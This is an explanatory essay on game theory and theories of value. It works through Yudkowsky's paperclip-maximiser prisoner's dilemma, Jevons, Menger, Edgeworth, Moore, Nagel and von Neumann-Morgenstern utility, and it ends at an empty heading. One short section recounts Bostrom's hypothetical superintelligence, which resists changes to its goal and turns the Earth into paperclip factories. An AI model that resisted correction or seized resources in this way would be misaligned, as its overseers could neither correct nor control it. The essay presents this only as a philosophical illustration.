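# Paperclips and Human Lives: Assigning and Comparing Utilities in Games Between Agents with Different Values

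## The paperclip game and the terms it needs

Game theory studies situations in which an agent's outcome depends on other agents' choices as well as its own. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the subject its first general mathematical form in 1944, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. To describe such a situation, a theorist lists the players and their possible moves, works out the result of every combination of moves, and gives each player a number for each result. A higher number means the player prefers that result. When both players want money, or both want to stay out of prison, few people ask what the numbers mean, because they seem to measure the same thing for everyone. The numbers are harder to interpret when the players want entirely different things.

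Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) describes a game of this harder kind. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a material called substance S can cure. Humanity can produce it only with the help of a paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent whose only aim is to increase the number of paperclips. The maximiser comes from another universe and can turn substance S into paperclips. Each side has one chance to seize an extra share of S before the connection between the universes collapses, but seizing it destroys some of the substance. A side defects (D) if it seizes an extra share and cooperates (C) if it does not.

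Yudkowsky set up the game to remove the usual reasons to cooperate. The two sides have never met before and will never meet again after the game, so neither can earn a reputation or take revenge. The agent cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humanity cannot influence it by offering to make paperclips in ours or threatening to destroy them. The agent also has no feelings, so it takes no pleasure in gaining paperclips and feels no pain when betrayed.

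The table and the two-letter outcome names both list humanity first and the paperclip agent second. The first number in each pair is lives saved, in billions, and the second is paperclips gained.

| | Paperclip agent: C | Paperclip agent: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity: C** | CC = (2, 2) | CD = (0, 3) |
| **Humanity: D** | DC = (3, 0) | DD = (1, 1) |

Yudkowsky gives no quantities of S, but a simple story fits the payoffs. If a paperclip takes one unit of S, and a billion cures also take one unit, then the players receive four units when both cooperate, three when one side seizes S and two when both do, so each seizure wastes one unit. In this story, S is a common measure of what the two goods take to make, but that doesn't settle how much either is worth to anyone.

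Humanity ranks the outcomes DC, CC, DD, CD, from best to worst, and the agent ranks them CD, CC, DD, DC. If the agent cooperates, humanity saves three billion people by defecting instead of two, and if the agent defects, humanity saves one billion by defecting instead of none. Defecting saves a billion more people either way, so in game theory terms D strictly dominates C for humanity. D also strictly dominates C for the agent, which gets one more paperclip by defecting whatever humanity does. Both therefore defect, although CC would have given each side twice as much of what it wants as DD does. If humanity defects to save an extra billion people, the agent gets two fewer paperclips, and if the agent defects to get an extra paperclip, two billion fewer people are saved.

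This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play a version of it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of the two prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists. In the usual notation, a player gets T (the "temptation") for defecting alone, R (the "reward") when both cooperate, P (the "punishment") when both defect, and S (the "sucker" payoff, unrelated to the substance) for cooperating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S for each player, and here both players have 3 > 2 > 1 > 0. Each inequality compares two results for the same player, so humanity can see that D dominates C without knowing how the agent values paperclips.

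Talking beforehand would not get the players to cooperate, because nothing enforces a promise. Taking turns would not either. If humanity moved first and cooperated, the other agent would still get three paperclips by defecting and only two by cooperating. Humanity would foresee this and defect.

### Outcomes, utilities and payoffs

An *outcome* is a complete result of a game, including everything that any player cares about. The outcome CC includes both the pair of moves and their results: two billion of the sick recover, two billion do not, and another universe has two more paperclips.

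A *preference* is an agent's ranking of one outcome above another, as when humanity ranks DC above CC. The ranking need not involve any feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory, many theorists want the theory to cover any kind of agent, including bees and firms, so they identify an agent's preferences by what its behaviour consistently tends to bring about. By that standard, the paperclip agent qualifies as a player. Treating humanity as a single player is arguably stranger, because it assumes that billions of people share one ranking, which they seldom do.

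A *utility function* turns preferences into numbers. The weakest kind records only their order. The encyclopedia gives the example of three ranked bundles of goods, which could be numbered 3, 2 and 1 or just as well 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. It describes such numbers as "not measuring any quantity of anything". Humanity's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 could likewise become 100, 12, 5 and −40. D would still dominate C, and humanity would still prefer CC to DD.

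When a game involves chance, ranking the outcomes is not enough. A utility function in the full sense assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when its probability-weighted average is higher. This is a much stronger requirement than ranking. If 3, 2 and 1 are humanity's utilities in this sense, then humanity must be indifferent between CC (two billion lives) for certain and a fair coin toss between DC (three billion) and DD (one billion). Humanity might be indifferent, but the story of substance S doesn't establish that it is.

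A *payoff* is the utility a player gets from an outcome, as entered in the table of a game. A *material payoff* is the quantity of a good that the player receives. In the encyclopedia's version of the prisoners' story, the material payoffs are prison sentences of zero, two, five and ten years, and the corresponding payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0. The result of a game need not be something tangible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* mentions money, but also winning and feeling guilt, and adds that game theory concerns only how the players evaluate such results.

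Yudkowsky's table above gives material payoffs, in lives and paperclips. Anyone who treats it as a finished game has already converted these amounts into utilities. One commenter on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* made the conversion explicit, counting a billion lives as one unit of utility for humanity and a paperclip as one unit for the agent.

Payoffs include everything a player cares about, so the players in a prisoner's dilemma need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines two saints, one of whom wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other the children of Bogotá. An aid agency will give most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's city, and least if each names her own. Each saint does better for her own children by naming her own city, whatever the other does, so together they get the smallest donation. Their situation is closer to the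 paperclip game than the prisoners' is, because each player pursues a good that the other ignores. One large difference is that people might hesitate to compare paperclips with human lives, but hardly anyone would hesitate to compare a meal in Calcutta with a meal in Bogotá.

The remaining terms describe outcomes from the point of view of both players at once. A *Nash equilibrium*, after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of moves from which no player can gain by changing its own move alone. DD is the only one here. If humanity alone switched to C it would lose its billion lives, and if the agent alone switched it would lose its paperclip, whereas from CC either side gains by switching. (One early reader took CC for the equilibrium. Yudkowsky's own table has humanity in the columns, and another reader blamed the mistake on that.)

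An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* when no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. DD is not efficient, because CC is better for both players. The other three outcomes are efficient, since moving from any of them to another outcome makes at least one player worse off. Efficiency therefore rules out only DD and does not rank the rest. CD, in which nobody is cured and the agent has three paperclips, is as efficient as DC, in which three billion people live and the agent has none.

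### Where the paperclip maximiser comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He thought it perfectly possible for a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, to have a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as it could, and to resist any attempt to change that goal. He later describes how well-meaning programmers might create such a machine by making a mistake in designing its goal system. The machine then starts to turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

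It is uncertain who first thought of the paperclip maximizer. A LessWrong wiki page, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, credits the first mention to Yudkowsky, on the Extropians mailing list. His message dates from March 2003 and Bostrom presented his paper that summer, but people write conference papers months before presenting them. According to the wiki, the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips carry little emotional weight, unlike a cure for cancer or victory in a war. Yudkowsky has since said that he had a different failure in mind, in which the designers give the machine some other goal but its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to humans. How the agent acquired its goal makes no difference to the game.

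### What the table leaves open

The payoff table uses "2" for both two billion lives and two paperclips, and both uses need justification. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the agent's utility as linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, so two equally durable paperclips count for exactly twice as much as one. No one has defined humanity's utility in a similar way, so it is unclear whether the third billion lives are worth as much to humanity as the first. Even if the numbers in each column were justified separately, the "2" in one column might not mean the same as the "2" in the other.

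The paperclips raise the question of whether a thing has value if only one player wants it. In this story, humanity would give up nothing for a paperclip in another universe, and the agent would give up nothing for a human life. One could say that paperclips have value because somebody wants them, that they have value only for the agent, or that they are worthless and the agent is wasting medicine. Yudkowsky writes that the agent clearly should let humanity have all of substance S, but that it doesn't do what it should and only maximises paperclips. This leaves open what kind of "should" he means, if it gives the agent no reason to act.

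If the payoffs are compared across players, the step from DC to CC gives the agent twice what it takes from humanity, since the agent goes from 0 to 2 and humanity from 3 to 2. Yet Yudkowsky describes the same step as "so great a sacrifice by us, for so little gain by the paperclip maximizer". Adding each pair of numbers gives 4 for CC, 2 for DD, and 3 for both DC and CD, which would make three paperclips as good a result as three billion lives. Most people will feel that something has gone wrong, but it is harder to say where. The fault might lie in the particular numbers, in adding them, or in assuming that the two columns share a unit. Early readers of the post disagreed about this. One was pleased that it put the payoffs in "incomparable utilities", while another objected that nobody could call the equilibrium worse than some other outcome without first comparing the players' utilities.

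## Value in things and value for agents, 1871 to the 1980s

Only one player in the paperclip game cares about paperclips in another universe. Economists have treated such differences as ordinary since the 1870s, when they began to locate value in what people want rather than in the goods themselves. Some philosophers have held that a thing cannot be good for one agent only. Both may be partly right, because the economists' claim was weaker than the one these philosophers rejected.

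### The value of one more unit

According to Econlib's *William Stanley Jevons*, three economists independently developed the same theory: Jevons in Manchester, Carl Menger in Vienna and Léon Walras in Lausanne. They held that the value a person puts on a good depends on what one more unit would add to what she already has. Economists call this addition *marginal utility*, and it usually shrinks as she gets more. A thirsty person gets a great deal from a first glass of water, less from a second, and eventually refuses another.

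Jevons argued in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871) that utility arises from a thing's relation to someone's wants and is not inherent in the thing, so nobody can say absolutely that some objects have utility and others lack it. Unreaped wheat has no utility, and neither does a diamond that the searcher overlooks. Portions of the same good also differ in utility. A quart of water a day keeps a person alive and several gallons are useful for cooking and washing, but more than that makes little difference and may even be a nuisance. Jevons wrote *u* for the total utility of a quantity *x* of a good, and du/dx for its "final degree of utility", which is the extra utility per unit from a very small addition to *x*.

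This distinction explains why people pay so much for diamonds and so little for water, which they cannot live without. (Economists often say that this paradox defeated their predecessors, a story that White (2003) calls a fable.) Suppose that a woman has ten litres of water a day. The first litre is worth 10 to her, the second 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth, while a first diamond would be worth 4. All her water together is worth 55, far more than the diamond, but she never has to choose between all her water and a diamond. She would give up the tenth and ninth litres for the diamond, since together they are worth only 3, but not the eighth as well, since the three are worth 6. If a drought left her with only two litres, worth 10 and 9, she would not give up even one, although the water, the diamond and her tastes had not changed.

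For Menger, a good has value for someone when some want of theirs would go unsatisfied without it. His example was a man alone on an island with one spring. The man can use a hundred units of water a day. He needs twenty to keep himself and his most necessary animals alive and the next forty to protect his health, and he uses the rest for things like a flower garden. When the spring gives thousands of units, he loses nothing if one runs into the sea, so Menger gave a single unit no value. He put its value at 1 when the spring gives ninety units, about 6 when it gives forty, and 10 when it gives only twenty. By Menger's test, a paperclip in the other universe has value for the paperclip agent and none for humanity. His numbers compare the satisfactions of one person, and he did not need to compare the islander's 10 with anyone else's.

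Jevons described utility in two ways, only one of which fits the paperclip agent. He called it an addition to a person's happiness, the sum of pleasure created and pain prevented. Nothing has utility in this sense for the agent, because it has no feelings. But he also wrote that whatever an individual "is found to desire and to labour for" has utility for that individual, and he warned against narrowing the word on moral grounds. Paperclips have utility for the agent in this second sense. Jevons could use both descriptions because he assumed that people work for what pleases them. Game theorists who admit bees and firms as players still tie utility to desire, but no longer to pleasure.

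Jevons also believed that everyone's desire for a commodity weakens as they get more of it. The paperclip maximiser is an exception, since it values its millionth paperclip as much as its first. Human lives fit his law badly too. The woman's tenth litre of water is worth little to her because the other nine have already met her more urgent needs, but the last of three billion patients needs the cure as badly as the first. Jevons's reason for expecting the value of water to fall therefore does not apply to the third billion lives, whatever one thinks they are worth.

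### What two people gain by trading

People trade because each prefers what the other has to what he gives up. Menger illustrated this with two farmers, one with plenty of grain and the other with plenty of wine. Suppose the first has 8 sacks of grain and 2 kegs of wine, and the second has 2 sacks and 8 kegs. Each farmer's utility is the number of his sacks times the number of his kegs, so the more grain he has, the less wine he would give for another sack. The farmers swap sacks for kegs, one for one.

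| Sacks swapped | First farmer's sacks and kegs | First farmer's utility | Second farmer's sacks and kegs | Second farmer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 and 2 | 16 | 2 and 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 7 and 3 | 21 | 3 and 7 | 21 |
| 2 | 6 and 4 | 24 | 4 and 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 5 and 5 | 25 | 5 and 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 and 6 | 24 | 6 and 4 | 24 |

At the start, the first farmer would trade away a little grain at a quarter of a keg of wine per sack, and the second would accept it at four kegs per sack. Both valuations can be correct because each describes a farmer; they would contradict each other if they described the grain. Both farmers can gain from trading because their valuations differ. After three swaps, each values a sack at one keg, and they stop.

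In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth gave a general theory of such exchanges. The HET Website's *Indeterminacy of Contract* traces his interest to an unsatisfactory discussion of barter in Jevons's book. Edgeworth's own example has Robinson Crusoe paying Friday for his labour. He looked for the deals that are now called Pareto-efficient, and he named them the *contract curve*. Let P be one party's utility, Π the other's, and x and y the amounts that change hands. On the curve,

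(∂P/∂x)(∂Π/∂y) = (∂P/∂y)(∂Π/∂x),

which means that both parties would trade a little more of one good for the other at the same rate. For the two farmers this happens whenever each has as many sacks as kegs. At one end of the range that both would accept, the first farmer has 4 of each and a utility of 16, no better than before, while the second has 6 of each and a utility of 36. At the other end their positions are reversed. Edgeworth concluded that two people bargaining alone have no determinate settlement. Both want some deal on the curve, and they pull in opposite directions along it.

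Doubling every value of Π doubles both sides of the equation, so the same deals satisfy it. An observer can therefore find the contract curve without knowing whether a unit of one farmer's utility is larger than a unit of the other's. To choose a point on the curve by asking who gains more, the observer would have to compare the farmers' satisfactions, and Lionel Robbins challenged such comparisons in 1932.

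The farmers differ only in what they own, so if they exchanged barns, each would value goods as the other had. The paperclip agent and humanity want different things, and no redistribution of goods would change that. Edgeworth's mathematics covers both cases, because P and Π can represent any wants. But a philosopher could accept all of this and still deny that paperclips are good for the agent in any sense that gives it a reason to make them.

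### Moore's objection

The philosopher G. E. Moore (1903), in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, asked what anyone could mean by "my own good". He was attacking egoism, the doctrine that each person should treat his own greatest happiness as the only good thing there is. Henry Sidgwick had defended egoism as a rational position, on the ground that nobody can prove that the difference between a man's own happiness and another's is not "for him all-important". Moore thought that the words "for him" added nothing but confusion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

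1. When a person calls something her own good, what belongs to her is the thing, or her possession of it. Its goodness cannot belong to her, any more than a thing can exist for one person only.
2. So if she is right to call it good, it is good absolutely that she should have it.
3. If it is good absolutely that she should have it, everyone else has as much reason to aim at her having it as she has.
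4. An action is justified only if it realises the greatest possible amount of what is good absolutely.

An egoist who says that his own happiness is the only thing worth pursuing must then mean that it is the only good. Since he says the same about each other person's happiness, he believes that many different things are each the only good, which Moore called "an absolute contradiction". In Moore's view, everyone has an equal reason to pursue one person's happiness, but only as far as they are able to and only if it does not crowd out something more valuable.

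Moore also considered the other possible meanings of "good for him". It might mean that the thing will belong to the person alone, or that by aiming at it he will do the most good he can. It might mean that he desires the thing or thinks it good, or that it is fitting for him to aim at what is his. Moore argued that in every case the thing is either good absolutely or not something the person is justified in pursuing.

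Moore's dilemma applies to the paperclip agent even though the agent is not an egoist. It wants paperclips to exist and does not care about owning or enjoying them. Either the paperclips are good, and humanity has some reason to want them in a universe it will never see, or they are not good, and the agent has no reason to make them. Most people would choose the second answer.

But Jevons needed only desire, which Moore dismissed as a source of reasons, and a game theorist needs only desire too. The agent's payoff of 3 in CD means that the agent ranks CD first. Moore could agree and still say that ranking an outcome first gives nobody a reason to bring it about. His argument, even if sound, doesn't change the payoff table, but it challenges the stronger claim that the agent is justified in making paperclips.

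Moore's argument is also weaker than it looks, because the contradiction disappears if "for him" stays in the sentence. "Each person's happiness is the only ultimate good for that person" is no more contradictory than "each person's left hand is the only left hand that person has". Moore deletes the qualifier because he thinks goodness cannot be relative to anyone, and he offers little support for this beyond saying that it is obvious on reflection.

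### Reasons that belong to one agent

Nagel's *The Limits of Objectivity* (1980) set out the distinction that later philosophers use to answer Moore. A reason is *agent-neutral* if its general form need not mention the person who has it. For example, the fact that something would reduce the amount of misery in the world is an agent-neutral reason if it gives anyone a reason to want that thing. A reason is *agent-relative* if its general form must mention the person who has it, as in "anyone has a reason to want what is in his own interest". On that principle, if an event would benefit Jones and harm Smith, Jones has a reason to want it and Smith has a reason to want it not to happen. Nagel took the two terms from Derek Parfit. In 1970, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* notes, Nagel had called agent-relative reasons "subjective" and agent-neutral reasons "objective".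 Those names were misleading, because on his later view both kinds are objective, since Smith can see from outside that Jones has a reason and would be mistaken to deny it.

*Agent-relative value* is value that gives a reason to one agent and not necessarily to others. Someone who believes in it rejects Moore's second premise, that a thing can be good for a person only if her having it is good absolutely. Without that premise, the fact that something is good for one person implies nothing about everyone else's reasons. Moore confused recognising that someone has a reason with having that reason oneself. Nagel pointed out that a person who accepts an agent-relative principle need not want other people to act on it. Humanity could accept that the agent has a reason to defect and still hope that it cooperates.

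Many reasons in ordinary life may be agent-relative. Lecture notes on Nagel from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) list reasons of autonomy, which limit how much of our lives we must give up for the general good, and reasons not to mistreat people ourselves, which differ from reasons to minimise mistreatment overall. They also list obligations to people close to us, such as our children, although Nagel was less confident that these are truly agent-relative. There is also a possible position between Moore's and the egoist's. Edgeworth had already described people for whom the happiness of others "counts for a fraction" of their own. On this view, everyone would have some reason to care about Jones's happiness, but Jones would have more.

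The economist Amartya Sen extended the idea from reasons to the value of outcomes. In 1982 he discussed, without recommending, moralities with *evaluator relativity*, in which the same state of affairs can be better from one person's position and worse from another's. Sen saw that a verdict could depend on the evaluator's position without depending on who the evaluator is, so this relativity need not make value a matter of opinion. Similarly, whether "the station is nearby" is true depends on where the speaker is standing, but everyone standing in the same place should give the same answer.

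Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, objects that Sen combined two different ideas, and that relativity belongs in the theory of practical reasoning, not the theory of value. In the paperclip game, Sen's version would allow CD to be a better outcome from the agent's position. If Thomas is right, one might instead say that the agent has a reason to bring about CD even though it is no better from any position. The payoffs would be the same under both views.

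Moore could call one outcome better than another without saying for whom. Someone who gives up his premise and thinks that all value is agent-relative can no longer do this. Humanity and the agent can agree that CC is better than DD for each of them, but when one prefers DC and the other CD, on this view there is no further fact about which outcome is better.

It is also hard to say which relations give an agent reasons. If wanting something is enough, cruel and pointless aims supply reasons as good as any others. If only interests, promises and family ties count, an agent with no feelings and no ties may have no reasons at all, however many paperclips it makes. Agent-relative value shows how paperclips *could* be good for the agent and for nobody else, but a further argument is needed to show that they are. A reader of *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* raised a similar problem about the claim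 that the agent should give up substance S, objecting that Yudkowsky had endorsed an account of "should" that does not apply to paperclip maximisers.

Nagel thought that some value was agent-neutral, and he made what is probably the best case for that view. Suppose that you are in hospital and the man in the next bed is groaning in pain. He has a reason to want a painkiller, but how does his pain give you a reason to want him to have one? Nagel calls the question crazy, since your reason is that the man's pain is just as awful as yours. Unlike Moore, Nagel does not claim that his opponent contradicts himself. He borrows David Hume's example of someone who prefers the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger, and says that this preference is objectively wrong even if the person is consistent and has all his facts right.

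Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, replies that equal awfulness does not establish Nagel's conclusion. Your pain could be as awful for you as the man's is for him without either giving a reason to anyone else. Nagel would have to show that the awfulness is itself agent-neutral, and Carlson finds no argument for this. Carlson seems right about the logic, but Nagel had already conceded that logic alone does not settle the question. Their dispute depends on whether anyone can really believe that the groaning man's pain is bad only for him. Korsgaard, in *The Reasons We Can Share*, rejects the choice between the two kinds of value and holds that values are intersubjective, arising from the relations between people. It is hard to see what relation could connect humanity to an agent it has never met before and will never meet again, though whether humanity owes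 the agent anything became a separate dispute.

If Nagel is right about pain, the two columns of the payoff table do not matter equally. The suffering of the sick gives everyone, including the paperclip agent, a reason to want them cured, while nobody suffers for lack of a paperclip. This would explain why people do not see three paperclips as a fair match for three billion lives. Having this reason would not change how the paperclip agent plays. Nagel allows that someone can have a reason and remain unmoved by it even with perfect information, and the paperclip agent would be an extreme case.

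### Differences that evidence can settle

Sometimes two agents value a thing differently because one of them is wrong about it. If a government believed that substance S was useless against the disease, it might give its share away. A clinical trial could correct the mistake, and the government would then want S without having changed its aims. Humanity and the paperclip agent, however, could agree on how many people S cures and how many paperclips it makes and still rank DC and CD in opposite orders. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the difference would remain if all of both agents' factual beliefs were corrected. Moore would call what remains a disagreement too, about which things are good, but no measurement of S could show who was mistaken.

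It can be hard to tell whether real people want a thing for itself or for what it will buy. One commenter on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* compared the paperclip maximizer to the Spanish conquerors of Mesoamerica, who craved gold so much that some of the inhabitants reportedly asked, "Do they eat gold?" The inhabitants were looking for a fact that would explain the demand, while the commenter saw only a strange aim. Another commenter replied that in a sense the Spaniards did eat gold, as people today eat banknotes. If the Spaniards wanted gold for what it would buy, their aims were less strange than they looked.

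### What a paperclip would fetch

A thing has *final value* for an agent who wants it for its own sake, and *exchange value* for an agent who can trade it for something else. Menger contrasted exchange value with use value. An optician's stock of spectacles is usually of no use to the optician but has exchange value, while a pair ground for one person's eyes may be very useful to her but sell for almost nothing. Use value also differs from final value, since people seldom want spectacles for their own sake. A paperclip has a little use value for a human because it holds paper together, but no final value.

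A paperclip could still have an enormous exchange value. Imagine that the agent shared our universe and cared about paperclips here, and that one unit of S still made either one paperclip or a billion cures. After CC each side has two units. The agent would give up a unit for anything more than one paperclip, and humans can make paperclips out of steel wire for next to nothing. If humans bought both of the agent's units for two paperclips each, four billion people would live instead of two billion, and the agent would have four paperclips instead of two. Two paperclips would have bought a billion lives, although nobody on Earth cared about paperclips for their own sake. The price could also have been far higher, since humanity would presumably have paid billions of paperclips per unit if it had to. As Edgeworth found for Crusoe and Friday, the players' preferences alone do not determine where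 between the two limits they would settle.

In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, however, the agent cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so a paperclip on Earth has no final value for the agent and no exchange value for humanity. This also requires that paperclips can't cross between the universes. If humans could send paperclips through the connection before it collapsed, the agent would want them as much as any others. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss transport, but he seems to assume it is impossible.

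Without paperclips to trade, substance S is the only good to divide, and each side wants all of it. The farmers both gained from trade because they had two goods and valued them at different rates. Humanity and the agent cannot both gain by trading only S.

Humanity and the agent could still exchange restraint. By its own reckoning, each side would gain twice as much from the other's restraint as it would lose from its own. Menger wrote that two parties can trade only if each values what the other has more than what it would give up, both recognise this, and both have the power to carry out the exchange. They lack only that power, because nothing enforces a promise between them.

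## Utility measured by gambles, from 1944

Menger put numbers on his islander's satisfactions, but he had no way to measure them. A person's choices show that she prefers one thing to another, but not by how much. Some economists, the *ordinalists*, therefore wanted to keep the ranking and drop the numbers. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, this would have undermined the advice to maximise average utility under uncertainty, since a ranking has no average. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey solved this problem by pointing out that people's choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order of their preferences. Von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Morgenstern in 1944.

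Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. To find out which preference is stronger without asking her how much she enjoys each drink, von Neumann and Morgenstern would offer her either a cup of coffee or a fair coin toss that gives her tea on heads and milk on tails. If she takes the coffee, they infer that her preference for coffee over milk is stronger than her preference for tea over coffee. If she takes the toss, they infer the reverse.

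### The axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated axioms for such choices in 1944 and added a proof to their book's second edition in 1947. Modern textbooks usually give four conditions, which apply to gambles and treat a certain outcome as a gamble with only one prize:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
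- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some chance of A, with C otherwise, is exactly as good to it as B.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise. If it is indifferent between A and B, it is indifferent between those two gambles as well.

The theorem is that any agent whose preferences satisfy these four axioms has a utility function whose probability-weighted average ranks gambles exactly as the agent does. Conversely, any agent that ranks gambles by such an average satisfies all four.

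The HET Website proves the theorem by constructing a utility function for whole gambles and then showing that it must be an average over their prizes. The argument is short when there are only a few outcomes, as in the paperclip game. If B is the agent's best outcome and W its worst, then by continuity each outcome X is exactly as good as a gamble that gives B with some probability p and W otherwise. We can define the utility of X as p. By independence, replacing each prize in a gamble with its equivalent mixture of B and W leaves the gamble exactly as good as before. The new gamble's only prizes are B and W, and its total chance of B is the average utility of the original prizes. Because the agent prefers B to W, it prefers whichever gamble has the higher chance of B, which is the one with the higher average utility.

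The axioms exclude some agents that seem reasonable. Suppose a woman likes paperclips a little but would not accept any risk to a human life for any number of them. She prefers a million paperclips to none, and none to a death, but she would choose no paperclips for certain over any gamble between the million and a death, however unlikely the death. This violates continuity, so no utility function of this kind fits her preferences. But few people live by such a rule, because driving to a shop to buy paperclips puts pedestrians at some risk.

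Independence is easy to violate. Suppose an official would rather save two billion people for certain than have a 90% chance of saving three billion and otherwise save nobody. Independence then requires her to prefer a 10% chance of saving two billion to a 9% chance of saving three billion, because each of these gambles is a one-in-ten chance of getting one of the original options. Many people reverse their preference between choices like these when the prizes are money, and the economist Maurice Allais raised problems of this kind against the theory in 1953. Defenders usually answer that these people are making a mistake. *Pinpointing Utility*, an essay on LessWrong, also recommends the axioms, but it treats the wish for consistent preferences as one more intuition, which might have to be given up if it caused too much trouble.

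### How to measure the utility of saving lives

To measure humanity's utility for the outcomes of the paperclip game, first set u(0 lives) = 0 and u(3 billion) = 1. These two numbers are as arbitrary as the 0 and 100 that Celsius thermometers give to freezing and boiling water. Then offer humanity a choice between saving two billion people for certain and a chance p of saving three billion, with nobody saved otherwise. Adjust p until humanity finds the options equally good. At that point,

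u(2 billion) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If p is 2/3, the gamble saves two billion people on average, the same as the certain option, so humanity treats this choice as if only the average number of lives mattered. If p is 0.9, the gamble has to save 2.7 billion on average before humanity finds it as good as saving two billion for certain. For this more cautious humanity, the first two billion lives account for nine tenths of the difference in utility between the worst outcome and the best, and the third billion accounts for the remaining tenth.

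Another question of the same form gives the utility of saving one billion people. Suppose that the cautious humanity finds saving one billion for certain as good as a 60% chance of saving three billion, so that its utilities for saving zero, one, two and three billion people are 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. A fair coin toss between DC and DD then has an average utility of 0.8, so humanity prefers CC for certain, which has a utility of 0.9. Defection still dominates, but humanity gains much less from it when the agent cooperates (0.1) than when the agent defects (0.6). The paperclip agent's utility is linear by definition, so its p for two paperclips is exactly 2/3, and it would give up two certain paperclips for a 67% chance of three.

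The cautious humanity may care about the third billion people as much as about the first. An official could care about every patient equally and still insist on p = 0.9 because she dreads the chance that nobody is cured. *Pinpointing Utility* discusses a similar case about years of life. In its account, saying that each extra year has the same utility only means that you would take a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling your remaining lifespan and a 40% chance of killing you. Good reasons to value every year equally don't bear on your utility function if they have nothing to do with risk.

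Von Neumann and Morgenstern went further and thought that such choices gave a plausible estimate of how strong one preference is compared with another. The encyclopedia article *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* says the numbers have meaning only through the probabilities in the gambles. That reading seems safer, because the 0.9 reflects both how much humanity values the third billion lives and how it feels about risk, and this procedure cannot separate the two.

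### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

Someone else could measure humanity's preferences and get different numbers. Suppose u represents an agent's preferences, and let v = au + b, where a is positive. For any gamble, the average of v is a times the average of u, plus b. Whichever gamble has the higher average u also has the higher average v, so v represents the same preferences.

No other kind of change preserves them. Suppose that u and v both represent the agent's preferences, and call its best and worst outcomes B and W. For any outcome X, continuity supplies a chance p of B, with W otherwise, that is exactly as good as X. Both functions must reflect that indifference, so

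u(X) = p·u(B) + (1 − p)·u(W), and

v(X) = p·v(B) + (1 − p)·v(W).

Solving each equation for p gives

[u(X) − u(W)] / [u(B) − u(W)] = p = [v(X) − v(W)] / [v(B) − v(W)].

This rearranges to v(X) = a·u(X) + b, where a = [v(B) − v(W)] / [u(B) − u(W)] and b = v(W) − a·u(W). The number a is positive because both functions assign B a higher value than W, and neither a nor b depends on X. The agent's choices therefore determine its utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, like the one that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

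The table gives the cautious humanity's utilities on two scales that are equally correct.

| Lives saved | None | 1 billion | 2 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| v = 100u − 70 | −70 | −10 | 20 | 30 |

On both scales, the step from one billion to two is three times the step from two billion to three (0.3 and 0.1 on u, 30 and 10 on v). Changing scales preserves ratios of differences because a multiplies both differences and b cancels out. In terms of choices, the three-to-one ratio means that humanity is indifferent between saving two billion for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of saving three billion and a 25% chance of saving one billion.

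"Twice as good" has no such meaning. Saving two billion people is 1.5 times as good as saving one billion on u and −2 times as good on v. "Positive utility" has no such meaning either, since saving one billion people is positive on u and negative on v, and humanity makes the same choices either way. *Pinpointing Utility* illustrates this with a choice in hell where every option is terrible but none needs a negative number. A date with Satan is the least bad, so it gets 1, a paperclip maximiser's takeover gets 0, and a month as a whale in a lake of fire gets about 0.999.

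Utilities measured by gambles also cannot show whether one player gains more than the other loses. If the paperclip agent's utilities for zero, one, two and three paperclips are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, it gains 2/3 from a move from DC to CC. Humanity loses 0.1 on the first scale, so the agent seems to gain more than humanity loses. On the second scale, humanity loses 10, which is fifteen times the agent's gain. No gamble that either player accepts or refuses could show which comparison is right. Requiring both players' scales to run from 0 to 1 would add a rule that does not follow from their choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that their method gave no basis for comparing different people's utilities.

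### Outcomes and objects

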